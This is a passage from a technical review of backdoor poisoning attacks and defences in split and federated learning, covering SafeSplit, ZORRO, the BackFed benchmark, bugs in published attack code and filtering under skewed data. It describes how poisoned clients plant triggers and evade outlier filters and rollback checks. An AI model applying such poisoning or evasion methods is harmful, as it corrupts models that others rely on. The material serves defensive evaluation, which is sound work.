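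## Split learning with clients in turn: SafeSplit and ZORRO

In U-shaped split learning, clients train one after another, so a backdoor can last for many rounds as later honest clients unknowingly build on the manipulated model (*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, 2025). Two defences check each client's work before the next client starts. The server does this in SafeSplit, by Rieger and colleagues, while in *ZORRO*, by Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues (2025), each client must check its own layers and prove that it did so.

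### Why comparing clients' updates fails

Comparing updates, as Krum does, makes sense only when all clients start from the same weights. Suppose clients with identical data train a model with a single weight, whose best value is 10, and each client moves the weight halfway to 10. In federated learning, every client starts from 0 and sends a change of 5. If the clients train in turn, the first changes the weight by 5, the second by 2.5, the third by 1.25 and the fourth by about 0.6. A filter would single out the first client as an outlier, even though its data is the same as the others'.

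The rules for combining updates don't carry over either. Trimmed mean has nothing to average, because there is only one model. Krum keeps the update with the lowest score, which may come from several turns ago, and going back to that checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) would discard all training since then. According to Rieger and colleagues, repeating the training without the suspects doesn't solve the problem. An attacker could behave well the first time and attack during the repeat, and a rule that always rejects someone would cause endless repeats.

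### How SafeSplit works

SafeSplit still compares updates, but in a form in which its designers expect a backdoor to stand out. Honest clients with different data mostly teach the model different things. A backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned, for instance by making it call some cars birds, so the attacker has to change the model more. With $N$ clients, the server does the following after each turn:

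1. It saves its backbone $B_t$ alongside those from the previous $N-1$ turns.
2. It takes the change made in each turn and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of slow and fast wave patterns. It keeps only the slow ones, where networks change most when they start to learn something new: $S_t = \text{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_t - B_{t-1})$. A turn's frequency score is the sum of the distances from its $S_t$ to the $N/2+1$ nearest others.
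3. It converts the weights of each backbone into points on a plane and measures how far their angles rotate from one turn to the next. The rotation score is the difference between this rotation and those of the most similar turns.
4. It goes back from the latest turn until it finds one that is among the $N/2+1$ lowest on both scores.
5. The next client continues from that backbone, with the matching head and tail, which the clients sign and pass along.

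The server doesn't expel a client whose turn it skips, so an honest client that it misjudges can contribute again in the next round.

With ten clients, SafeSplit accepts six of the ten saved backbones on each of its two scores. At least two backbones must therefore pass both, so the server always has a checkpoint to return to. But SafeSplit also rejects four backbones on each score when every client is honest, so the server will sometimes discard an honest client's training. In a test without attackers, SafeSplit lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.3% to 66.6%.

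### SafeSplit's own results

The main tests have ten clients, two of them malicious. Each client draws 80% of its data from all classes and 20% from one main class, except in the CIFAR-100 and traffic-sign tests, where all the data comes from all classes. The trigger is a coloured rectangle or, in one CIFAR-10 test, a striped background behind a car. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR).

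| Data and trigger | No defence | SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped background | 66.6% / 59.3% | 62.7% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 66.6% / 100.0% | 66.4% / 0.3% |
| MNIST, rectangle | 98.7% / 86.2% | 98.8% / 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, rectangle | 83.0% / 79.8% | 84.6% / 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 76.8% / 93.3% | 76.5% / 0.1% |
| German traffic signs, rectangle | 58.0% / 30.0% | 63.7% / 0.6% |

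Rieger and colleagues report that SafeSplit kept the ASR below 5% in all their experiments, and the results in the table are consistent with this. The ASRs for the striped background are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests a test set of about 150 images. If so, a true rate of up to about 2% could still produce zero successes.

The 0.3% ASR for the rectangle on CIFAR-10 is suspiciously low. In an appendix, the same paper adds the red rectangle to test images, and a harmless model labels 946 of them "bird", the target class. That is an ASR of 10.5%, partly because the rectangle covers some of the picture. Even without that effect, a harmless model with 66.4% accuracy and evenly spread errors would have an ASR of about 3.7%. Removing the whole backdoor should only lower the ASR to a harmless model's level, so the defended model probably answered "bird" unusually rarely. Its accuracy on real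 birds would show whether it had stopped recognising them.

SafeSplit also loses more accuracy than the table suggests. With no attacker, the CIFAR-10 model reached 69.3%, so SafeSplit's 62.7% against the striped background is a loss of 6.6 points. On three other networks the loss was 3.3 to 4.6 points. Some of this is unavoidable, because skipping malicious clients also removes their honest data. In ZORRO's tests, described below, that part of the loss was little more than a point in a similar set-up, so wrong rollbacks probably caused most of the rest.

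SafeSplit did well against attackers who knew how it works. In one test the attackers also knew the server's backbone and trained their model to keep its rotation score low. They reached an ASR of 51% to 62% with no defence and 0% with SafeSplit. Another attacker trained the backdoor only into the tail, which the server cannot see, but this attack failed even without a defence.

### SafeSplit measured again

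Dou and colleagues adapted SecureSplit, their embedding filter, to U-shaped split learning and compared it with SafeSplit, again with ten clients, two of them malicious. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | MNIST | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 94% | 62% / 72% | 95% / 92% | 65% / 87% |
| ANP | 59% / 44% | 61% / 42% | 93% / 22% | 60% / 39% |
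| VFLIP | 56% / 38% | 53% / 29% | 86% / 16% | 52% / 18% |
| SafeSplit | 66% / 32% | 60% / 15% | 97% / 23% | 60% / 27% |
| SecureSplit | 68% / 4% | 64% / 6% | 98% / 5% | 67% / 8% |

SafeSplit's ASR is now between 15% and 32%, although its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about what its designers measured. Several things differ between the two tests, or may differ:

- **The rotation formula.** The conference version of SafeSplit, which Dou and colleagues cite, measures one angle between successive backbones with an arccosine. In a later version, Rieger and colleagues write that this was an accident and replace it with an arctangent computed weight by weight. Anyone who programmed the defence from the conference paper would have built a different one.
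- **The attack.** Dou and colleagues say they used SafeSplit's backdoor attack, but don't specify which of its triggers. The undefended ASR of 94% is closer to that of the rectangle than to that of the striped background.
- **The data.** Only CIFAR-10 and MNIST appear in both papers.
- **The poison rate.** Rieger and colleagues' attacker normally poisons 75% of a malicious client's data. Dou and colleagues use 1% of all the training data in their main experiments and give no separate figure for this one.

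The poison rate matters most for SecureSplit, which keeps the records closest to the median and so needs most records to be clean. In U-shaped split learning, only one client trains at a time, so with 75% poisoning, most embeddings arriving during a malicious client's turn would carry the trigger. SecureSplit's ASR of 4% would then be surprising, unless the poison rate was much lower or the server filtered several clients' records together.

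The VFLIP row is also odd because VFLIP needs several clients' embeddings of the same record, but here each record belongs to a single client. Dou and colleagues don't explain how they adapted VFLIP.

They also report no attack-free row, so some of SafeSplit's ASR may not come from a backdoor. This is a real possibility on MNIST, where ZORRO's results show that a harmless model can react very strongly to a trigger. I don't expect it to explain the 32% on CIFAR-10.

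### How ZORRO checks the clients' layers

SafeSplit inspects the backbone, which the server holds. ZORRO inspects the head and tail, which the server must not see. A malicious client could lie about the result of its own inspection, so ZORRO requires a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Each client takes these steps:

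1. It receives the heads and tails of three earlier checkpoints, the changes that produced them, a pointer to the most trusted one and the previous client's proof. It checks the proof, and compares the models with fingerprints that the server has stored.
2. It trains from the trusted checkpoint, while the server uses the matching backbone.
3. It scores all four checkpoints, including its own new one. The score applies the DCT to the change in head and tail and adds up the absolute values of the slow components.
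4. It divides the oldest checkpoint's score by $\beta = 0.7$ and multiplies its own by $\beta$, then deletes the checkpoint with the highest score and points to the one with the lowest.
5. It proves to both the server and the next client that it did steps 3 and 4 correctly, and passes the three remaining checkpoints on.

Suppose the three old checkpoints score 10, 11 and 12, from oldest to newest, and an honest client's new one scores 15. The adjusted scores are 14.3, 11, 12 and 10.5, so the client deletes the oldest and the next client continues from the new one. If the new checkpoint is poisoned and scores 30, its adjusted score is 21 and the client has to delete it. But the next client would train on a poisoned checkpoint that scored only 15.

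If the attacker reports false scores, the proof fails and identifies it, and if it reports true ones, it will probably have to delete its own poisoned model. The proof covers only the inspection, so a client can still train on poisoned data.

ZORRO measures the size of each change instead of the distances between clients' changes, so it doesn't need an honest majority. But it needs at least one harmless checkpoint to start with, which the main experiments provide through three rounds of attack-free training.

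ZORRO inspects only the head and tail of the network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, these have 14,666 weights, while the backbone has 11.2 million. Checking so few weights keeps the proofs fast, at under ten seconds for a million weights, but leaves about 99.9% of the network unchecked. Sheybani and colleagues suggest combining ZORRO with a server-side defence, but they do not test an attacker who concentrates the backdoor in the backbone.

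### ZORRO's results against its reference rows

The default set-up again has ten clients, two of them malicious, but the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet experiments use 100 clients. Results are averages of three runs with different random seeds. Unlike SafeSplit, ZORRO reports an ideal-removal row for every dataset, in which training always continues from the latest harmless checkpoint. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

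| Data | Attack-free | No defence | ZORRO | Ideal removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.6% / 3.7% | 70.6% / 93.3% | 73.0% / 4.5% | 73.4% / 3.3% |
| MNIST | 99.3% / 0.2% | 67.7% / 100% | 99.3% / 37.0% | 99.2% / 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.7% / 1.2% | 84.7% / 100% | 86.2% / 1.4% | 86.4% / 1.5% |
| Forest cover types | 99.8% / 0.0% | 45.4% / 87.4% | 99.8% / 0.0% | 99.8% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.1% / 0.2% | 47.0% / 100% | 55.9% / 0.3% | 56.3% / 0.3% |
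| Tiny ImageNet | 66.4% / 0.1% | 58.5% / 100% | 66.9% / 0.1% | 66.7% / 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10, ZORRO's accuracy is 1.6 points below the attack-free model's. Ideal removal would lose 1.2 of those points, so the defence's own mistakes account for about 0.4. ZORRO's ASR is 1.2 points above ideal removal's, which is within the variation between seeds that Sheybani and colleagues found.

The choice of server made a larger difference. The experiments ran on two servers with different software versions, and the same default settings gave an undefended ASR of 93.3% on one and 80.4% on the other. With ZORRO, the ASR was 4.5% and 3.2%, respectively. Comparisons within a table are therefore safer than comparisons between tables, even in the same paper.

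The attacks on MNIST and the forest data cut clean accuracy by 32 and 54 points, drops that honest clients could notice by testing the model on their own data. A more careful attacker might be harder to detect, although ZORRO's ASR on CIFAR-10 did not rise when the attackers poisoned only 25% of their data.

### A harmless model with an ASR of 100%

*ZORRO* reports an ASR of less than 6% in its abstract, but the average on MNIST is 37.0%. Sheybani and colleagues attribute this to one of the three runs, in which the ASR was 100% even though the clients had immediately deleted every poisoned checkpoint. The other two runs must then have averaged about 5.5%.

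To find out how a model without a backdoor could have an ASR of 100%, they trained three more models with no malicious clients. They put the trigger, a white rectangle in the upper left corner, on test images of every digit. Each model classified all the triggered images as the same digit, but that digit differed from model to model. MNIST digits are always in the middle of a black background, so the models had never been trained on images with something bright in the corner. If the digit a model gives happens to be the attacker's target class, the model has an ASR of 100% even without a backdoor, and otherwise its ASR is close to 0%.

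This experiment shows that the effect exists, but not that it caused the bad run. The effect is still the best explanation, because every poisoned checkpoint was removed, so no honest client would have trained on one.

If each of the ten digits is equally likely to be the answer, a harmless model has a one in ten chance of hitting the target, and at least one of three runs would hit it 27% of the time. Over many runs, the average ASR of harmless models would be about 10%. The attack-free row gives 0.2% only because none of its runs hit the target, so subtracting it from ZORRO's 37.0% would wrongly attribute the remaining 36.8 points to the backdoor.

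The harmless CIFAR-10 model in the SafeSplit appendix has an ASR of 10.5% because of ordinary errors and because the rectangle covers part of the picture. Both affect every run to some degree, so an attack-free row can correct for them. The MNIST effect, by contrast, is all or nothing, and three runs are too few to average it out. Testing a harmless model with each digit in turn as the target class would reveal the effect, since one of the ten ASRs would be near 100%. Sheybani and colleagues looked for it on CIFAR-10 and did not find it.

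Without MNIST, the abstract's claim nearly holds. The only other exception at the default settings is a 6.2% ASR for an attack that disguises malicious updates with clipping and noise. The clients deleted every poisoned checkpoint in that test too, so a surviving backdoor probably doesn't explain the excess over ideal removal (2.8%) either.

### Removal rate and needless-rollback rate

Sheybani and colleagues could rule out a backdoor on MNIST because they recorded what the defence did as well as how the final model behaved. The removal rate is how often the client deletes a poisoned checkpoint when the list contains one. The needless-rollback rate is how often the defence passes over the latest harmless checkpoint and returns to an older one. On CIFAR-10, the removal rate was 86.1% and the needless-rollback rate was 8.0%.

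Together they show why a defence has a poor accuracy or ASR. These results are all from CIFAR-10, on the server where ZORRO's ASR was 3.2%:

| Defence | Clean accuracy / ASR | Removal rate | Needless rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal removal | 73.8% / 2.8% | 100% | 0% |
| ZORRO, $\beta=0.7$ | 73.5% / 3.2% | 94.7% | 3.0% |
| ZORRO, $\beta=0.5$ | 73.5% / 34.9% | 54.3% | 3.1% |
| ZORRO, $\beta=1$ | 23.6% / 0.0% | 100% | 89.7% |
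| k-means clustering | 52.1% / 4.7% | 100% | 87.9% |
| Frequency distances, as in SafeSplit | 61.5% / 12.2% | 54.6% | 86.4% |
| ZORRO with cosine distance | 71.0% / 80.4% | 31.1% | 0% |

With $\beta=1$, new checkpoints get no advantage, so the clients keep returning to old ones and the model barely learns. Its ASR of 0% is as meaningless as that of a model that always predicts "frog". The k-means row has a milder form of the same problem. Its rollback rate suggests that the defence, not the attack, lowered its accuracy to 52.1%.

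The row for frequency distances reports a test that uses only the frequency half of SafeSplit, applied to the short list of checkpoints. SafeSplit itself would compare ten backbones and also check their rotation, so this row is not a third measurement of that defence.

Neither the removal rate nor the rollback rate measures how often an honest client started from a poisoned checkpoint, which is how a backdoor spreads. The removal rate counts a poisoned checkpoint that stays in the list as a failure, even if nobody trains from it. On Fashion-MNIST the removal rate was only 58.8%, but the ASR was 1.4%, about the same as the 1.5% with ideal removal. On CIFAR-10 with $\beta=0.5$, the removal rate was similar, at 54.3%, but the ASR was 34.9%. The rollback rate was 0% with cosine distance, although the model's accuracy and ASR were exactly those of the undefended model.

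## BackFed and the search for a common benchmark

ZORRO's default settings gave different results on two servers, and separate research groups seldom use the same settings. BackFed is an attempt to fix this for federated learning. Dao and colleagues put 14 attacks and 17 defences into one program, so that every defence is tested with the same clients, data and attackers. BackFed runs the simulated clients in parallel, whereas two older tools, FLPoison and Backdoors101, run them one after another. With 100 clients per round, BackFed was more than seven times as fast as FLPoison.

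The settings and figures below come from the first version of the paper, dated July 2025. In the 2026 version, for the International Conference on Learning Representations, Dao and colleagues place more emphasis on errors in other researchers' code, which they say inflated the published strength of several attacks. They also find that most attacks need so much computation that a server could exclude them by setting a deadline. The July version has no timings for attackers.

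### The shared set-up

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | How the data is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | Artificially skewed |
| MNIST | 100 | 10 | Artificially skewed |
| FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits, 62 classes) | 3,550 | 30 | By writer |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 660,120 | 50 | By user |
| Reddit (next-word prediction) | 83,293 | 100 | By user |

A CIFAR-10 test of a defence has four stages:

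1. The clients train a model for 2,000 rounds with no defence and no attacker. It reaches a clean accuracy of 74.0%.
2. The server switches on the defence, and training continues for 300 rounds without attackers, so that the model adapts to the defence.
3. The attack runs for 300 rounds. The attacker controls 10% of the clients. The server picks clients at random, and any malicious client it picks poisons 20 of the 64 images in each training batch.
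4. The attacker stops, and training continues for another 300 rounds to show how long the backdoor lasts.

With random selection, an average of one of the ten clients in each CIFAR-10 round is malicious, but a third of rounds have no malicious clients and about a quarter have two or more.

Dao and colleagues report the mean ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest ASR in any round, and the backdoor's lifespan. They measure clean accuracy on a separate model, which they train from scratch with the defence and without an attacker. This shows how much the defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack, but the accuracy and ASR reported for a given defence come from different models.

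In BackFed, the server has no clean data, which rules out fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning. The attacker doesn't know which defence the server uses, so a good result is weak evidence that a defence would withstand an adaptive attack. BackFed tests no defences on its two language tasks. The attackers in those tasks poisoned all of their data and scaled up their updates, and the ASR stayed above 95% for the 200 rounds of the attack and the 200 rounds after it.

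### Settings that differ between papers

Researchers disagree most about when the attackers take part. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a malicious client that attacked in a single round with a greatly enlarged update. Wang and colleagues had an attacker take part once every ten rounds, and the paper that introduced Neurotoxin had all the attackers take part in every round of a set period. Dao and colleagues ran both a one-round attack and their own random schedule on CIFAR-10, and triggered both with the same kind of fixed patch. The table gives the ASR.

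| Defence | One round, enlarged updates | 300 rounds, random selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| RFA | 23.3% | 81.0% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |
| FoolsGold | 100.0% | 86.5% |

The ranking of the defences reverses when the attack lasts many rounds instead of one. Clipping and trimmed mean stop the one-round attack because an enlarged update is easy to shorten or trim. They hardly help against attackers who send ordinary-sized updates over many rounds, where trimmed mean did worse than no defence. Krum does better against the many-round attack than the one-round attack, because it selects updates that lie close to others, as the enlarged ones do. Krum failed against the one-round attack only on CIFAR-10. On handwritten characters, its ASR against that attack was 0.6%.

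A paper that tests only one schedule can therefore make clipping look nearly perfect or nearly useless. This also helps explain why clipping later failed despite early optimism, since a long attack with small updates doesn't need to exceed the limit.

The papers also skew the data to different degrees. Researchers usually split each class among the clients at random using a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls the skew. Clients' data differs more when $\alpha$ is lower. Published experiments use values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and BackFed uses 0.5.

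Another choice is whether the server weights clients by the amount of data they report, as the original federated averaging does. If nine honest clients have 500 images each and a malicious one claims to have 4,500, its update counts for half of the average, compared with a tenth under equal weights. BackFed uses equal weights, which lowers the ASR of any attacker who would have lied about its data.

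Finally, some experiments give all the malicious clients the same dataset. Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make backdoors last, depend on this. Dao and colleagues found that when each malicious client has its own data, their updates point in different directions and honest training overwrites the backdoor sooner. They treat separate data as the realistic case, but one person who controls ten clients could easily copy the same images to all of them, so BackFed may underestimate these attacks.

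### Errors in published code

Dao and colleagues also read the code that other researchers had released with their attacks. Most of it adds the trigger after preprocessing the image, for example after normalisation, which rescales the pixel values. A real attacker has to alter the image before that. A trigger added afterwards can have values that no photograph produces, and if the preprocessing includes random shifts and flips, they don't move the trigger, which always appears in the same place. Both effects should raise the ASR. The error could also weaken the attack. On CIFAR-10, white has a value of about 2 after the usual normalisation, so code that paints a patch with the value 1 makes it light grey.

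The released code for A3FL, an attack that adjusts its trigger to the current model, limits pixel values to between −2 and 2. Dao and colleagues call this impossible because the values must lie between 0 and 1. That is true only before normalization, since subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation normally gives values from about −2 to 2. On the 0-to-1 scale, the limit is wrong and gives the attacker four times the correct range. The attack became much weaker when Dao and colleagues corrected the code. Lachnit and Karame tested A3FL, as did Yan and colleagues, and any experiment that reused the released code unchanged probably reports too high an ASR.

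The 3DFed attack is designed to evade several defences, including DeepSight, which groups similar updates to find the malicious ones. 3DFed's code includes its own version of DeepSight, but the function that measures distances between groups has mistakes, so this version misses updates that the real DeepSight might catch. This raises 3DFed's ASR and makes DeepSight look weaker than it is.

Neurotoxin's code uses the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it. A network can memorise training images, so ASR will usually be higher on them than on new ones. The experiment also takes triggered images from only one class, whereas most others use all classes, so its ASR wouldn't be comparable with theirs even if the test images were new.

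Errors that inflate the ASR weaken claims that a defence fails more than claims that it works, because a defence that stopped a faulty, over-strong attack would probably stop the corrected one too. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their program may contain mistakes, and that FLAME's clustering is a likely place for them because it is sensitive to its settings.

### Results for aggregation rules

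The table shows the rules that change how the server combines updates, again on CIFAR-10 with random selection. The "rare images" attack is the edge-case attack of Wang and colleagues. The median takes the middle value for each weight. Robust learning rate (RLR) checks whether clients agree on which direction a weight should move, and can reverse the server's step when they do not.

| Rule | Clean accuracy, no attack | ASR, fixed patch | ASR, rare images | ASR, A3FL | Time to combine updates |
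|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 74.8% | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 0.35 s |
| Median | 54.1% | 59.5% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 0.33 s |
| RFA | 68.9% | 81.0% | 54.0% | 99.4% | 0.39 s |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | 82.6% | 57.3% | 100.0% | 0.36 s |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% | 48.9% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 0.40 s |
| Krum | 68.2% | 5.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 0.44 s |
| FoolsGold | 10.2% | 86.5% | 14.5% | 100.0% | 0.58 s |
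| RLR | 27.9% | 11.3% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 0.37 s |

Dao and colleagues list the accuracies and times under a FEMNIST heading, but the figures look like CIFAR-10 results. The 74.8% for plain averaging is close to the 74.0% of the CIFAR-10 starting model, and FoolsGold's 10.2% is about what a model would score on ten equal classes if it gave every image the same label.

Krum had the best combination of accuracy and ASR, losing 6.6 points of accuracy and allowing the lowest ASR against two of the three attacks. But on FEMNIST, it did worse than plain averaging against rare images, with an ASR of 96.5% compared with 91.6%. IBA, which trains a small network to generate its triggers, reached an ASR of 100% under Krum and every other rule except RLR, where it reached 60.8%.

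RLR's low averages are misleading. Its highest ASR was 100% against all five attacks Dao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, and its lifespan against the fixed patch was 97 rounds, although the ASR averaged only 11.3% just before the attack stopped. A model that kept collapsing to a single label for every image would behave like this, because its ASR would be either 0% or 100% after each collapse, depending on the label. The clean accuracy of 27.9% also suggests collapse, though it comes from the separate model trained from scratch.

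The high ASR of trimmed mean may also have a cause other than the rule itself. In BackFed, the server moves the model by only a fraction $\eta$ of the combined update:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\text{AGR}(\Delta w^1,\dots,\Delta w^K)$$

Here AGR is the aggregation rule, $K$ is the number of clients in the round and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. Dao and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.1 for the methods that use one. In a separate test with plain averaging, they found that a higher rate raised the ASR during the attack and made the backdoor fade faster afterwards. With the fixed patch, trimmed mean likewise had a higher ASR than plain averaging (82.6% against 58.2%) and a shorter lifespan (20 rounds against 263). Trimmed mean may have run at a higher rate, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of trimming.

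These results also weaken the case for the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which each attacker trains on one piece of the trigger. The paper that introduced DBA reported that it was stronger than an ordinary patch. In BackFed's tests, with the same total number of pixels and no defence, DBA had an ASR of 37.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 58.2% and 65.2% for the ordinary patch. In the original experiments the attackers took part together, but under random selection the pieces rarely arrive in the same round. When Dao and colleagues restored something like the original schedule, DBA became stronger and lasted longer. A low ASR for DBA is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless the attack is shown to work on the undefended model.

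### Results for filters

Dao and colleagues also recorded which updates each filter rejected. Precision is the share of rejected updates that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious updates that the filter rejected. In CIFAR-10 rounds with at least one attacker, about 1.5 of the ten updates are malicious on average, so a filter that rejected updates at random would have a precision of about 15%.

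| Filter | Precision / recall, fixed patch | ASR, fixed patch | ASR, A3FL | Honest updates rejected in rounds without attackers | Clean accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1% / 11.5% | 84.2% | 99.6% | 39.3% | 72.6% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% / 10.4% | 68.2% | 96.9% | 25.6% | 73.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% / 83.0% | 12.2% | 60.5% | 0.0% | 72.5% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% / 66.6% | 81.6% | 17.2% | 99.1% | 61.3% |
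| FLDetector | 40.0% / 20.0% | 51.9% | 93.5% | 5% | 74.1% |

FLAME did worse than a random filter. Its precision and recall imply that it rejected about four updates in each attacked round, nearly all of them honest. A malicious update that survived then made up about a sixth of the average instead of a tenth, which would explain why the ASR rose from 58.2% without a defence to 84.2%. Yan and colleagues also found FLAME weak on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 93.39% against a simple patch. Kim and colleagues measured an ASR below 10% for fixed triggers in a language model, so FLAME's weakness may not carry over to other tasks.

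Multi-Krum had an unfair advantage because Dao and colleagues told the server how many malicious updates each round contained, information no real server has. The server rejected exactly that many updates, which made precision and recall equal and false alarms impossible in rounds without attackers. Even so, A3FL reached an ASR of 60.5% against Multi-Krum.

BackdoorIndicator gives the model an extra task on unusual data and checks how each client's update affects that task. The benchmark's text says that A3FL and IBA defeated every filter, but its table shows that BackdoorIndicator cut A3FL's ASR from 96.9% to 17.2%. It did so by rejecting almost every update, which also keeps the model from learning anything useful. It caught 93.5% of A3FL's malicious updates with a precision of only 12.9%, and in rounds without attackers it rejected 99.1% of honest updates.

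Against IBA, BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.3% of the malicious updates, but the ASR was still 100%. The trigger probably works without much of a backdoor. Dao and colleagues report that optimised triggers reached an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning, because they exploit features that a clean model already associates with the target class. Filtering updates cannot remove that part of the ASR, so a fair test against IBA also needs to report the trigger's ASR on a model trained without an attack.

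FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones, has a precision of 40.0% and a recall of 20.0% against each of the five attacks. Identical figures for such different attacks suggest that its decisions didn't depend on the attack, or that the implementation is faulty.

The ranking of the filters also changes with the dataset. Against the fixed patch, DeepSight's recall was 10.4% on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on FEMNIST, where it looks like the best filter. Multi-Krum's recall was 83.0% on CIFAR-10 and 26.3% on FEMNIST.

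### Time as a third measure

A defence with good accuracy and a low ASR may still be too slow to use, but the aggregation rules in the table are all fast enough. FoolsGold, the slowest, takes 0.23 seconds longer per round than plain averaging, which adds less than eight minutes over 2,000 rounds. The median came out faster than plain averaging, so differences of a few hundredths of a second are probably noise.

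In the 2026 version, Dao and colleagues conclude that some defences combine updates too slowly for many uses, and that others lose too much accuracy. Kim and colleagues measured 63 seconds per round for FLAME on a language model, which fits the first conclusion. Methods that compare every pair of updates also slow down as rounds get larger, since 10 clients make 45 pairs and the 100 clients in each Reddit round make 4,950.

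BackFed lets the server set a deadline for each client's training and drop late updates, which can exclude attackers as well as slow honest clients. An IBA attacker keeps training its trigger generator until the local ASR passes a threshold, which could take far longer than honest training. A3FL and IBA attackers also have to agree on a common trigger, which adds communication. According to the 2026 version, most attacks need enough extra training to be vulnerable to such a deadline, so many published ASRs come from attacks whose updates a stricter server might have rejected.

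The protection a deadline gives depends on the attacker's hardware. Suppose honest phones need 20 seconds to train, the deadline is 60 seconds, and an attack takes five times as long as honest training. On a phone, the attack would take 100 seconds and miss the deadline, but an attacker using a computer twice as fast would finish in 50. A tighter deadline would stop that attacker, but it would also exclude people with old phones, whose data may differ from everyone else's.

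### More benchmarks, and results from one seed

Other benchmarks use different settings from BackFed's. *BackDFL* (2026) covers decentralised federated learning, in which clients combine one another's models without a central server. In it, 15% of clients are malicious and poison 25% of their data, compared with 10% and about 31% (20 of every 64 images) in BackFed. BackDFL also tests both one and five passes over each client's data per round. *Bkd-FedGNN* covers neural networks that process graphs. Results from these benchmarks aren't directly comparable with BackFed's, even for defences that share a name.

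BackFed's tables give no standard deviations, although results can vary a lot between random seeds. If a defence's ASR has a standard deviation of 20 points across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{2}$, or about 28 points. Two equally good defences would then differ by at least 28 points in about a third of comparisons.

That much variation is realistic. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of federated models that detect network intrusions, reports standard deviations of 10 to 31 points in some of its tests. When it increased the number of seeds from three to six, the ASR of one defence rose from 36% to 48%, and an advantage that had looked large and statistically significant on another dataset disappeared. The same caution applies to BackFed's smaller differences, such as the nine points between norm clipping and plain averaging.

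A large set of experiments with a single seed can still show a pattern. If one rule had a lower ASR than another under 90 of 100 combinations of settings, chance in individual runs would be an unlikely explanation. But a shared seed may give every experiment the same division of data and the same schedule of attackers. A schedule that happened to suit one rule would then help it in all 100 experiments, and detecting this would require repeating them with new seeds.

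## Detection defences when clients hold unequal data

Non-IID data makes honest clients' updates differ from one another, so an outlier filter may miss the attacker and remove honest clients with unusual data.

### How skewed data hides an attacker

Suppose a server tests the models of seven clients on a few images and rejects any whose accuracy is more than three median absolute deviations (MADs) below the median. The MAD is the typical distance from the median. Suppose also that the seventh client is malicious and its model scores 80%.

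| Clients' data | Honest clients' accuracies | Median | MAD | Attacker's distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 92, 93, 94, 95, 96, 97% | 94% | 2 points | 7 MADs |
| Skewed | 70, 84, 94, 97, 98, 99% | 94% | 5 points | 2.8 MADs |

The attacker is 14 points below the median in both cases. With skewed data, the server accepts the attacker and rejects the honest client at 70%, which is 4.8 median absolute deviations (MADs) from the median.

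*Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) reports this effect in a system that helps drones recognise fake GPS signals. When every client had the same mix of real and fake signals, the filter flagged the attacker in every round. When the share of fake signals ranged from 19% to 59% across clients, it flagged 8% of the attacker's rounds, and when the share ranged from 12% to 72%, it flagged none. In that last case, the attacker's weight in the average was slightly above an equal share.

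The length of an update can mislead a filter in the same way. In a test on highly skewed data in *Coward* (2025), the malicious client's updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients, while some honest clients with large, one-sided datasets looked extreme.

### The Dirichlet parameter

The Dirichlet distribution that researchers use to simulate skew produces random sets of shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, gave each of 100 clients 500 CIFAR-10 images with class shares

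$$q \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

where $p$ holds the average class shares, here 10% for each class. As $\alpha$ grows, all clients approach the same mix. As it approaches zero, each client holds a single class.

The table shows roughly what one client with 500 images might hold if the parameter for each class is 0.1 or 0.9. It lists the client's classes from largest to smallest, and which class is largest is random.

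| Parameter per class | Images in each of the ten classes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 335, 112, 38, 11, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.9 | 155, 99, 72, 54, 41, 30, 22, 14, 9, 4 |

With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and ten classes, two images picked at random from a client belong to the same class 55% of the time on average. At 0.9 the figure is 19%, and with perfectly even classes it would be 10%.

The same value of $\alpha$ can mean different things in different papers. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by $p$, so their $\alpha = 1$ gives each of the ten classes a parameter of 0.1. The more common method divides each class among the clients, which also gives the clients different amounts of data.

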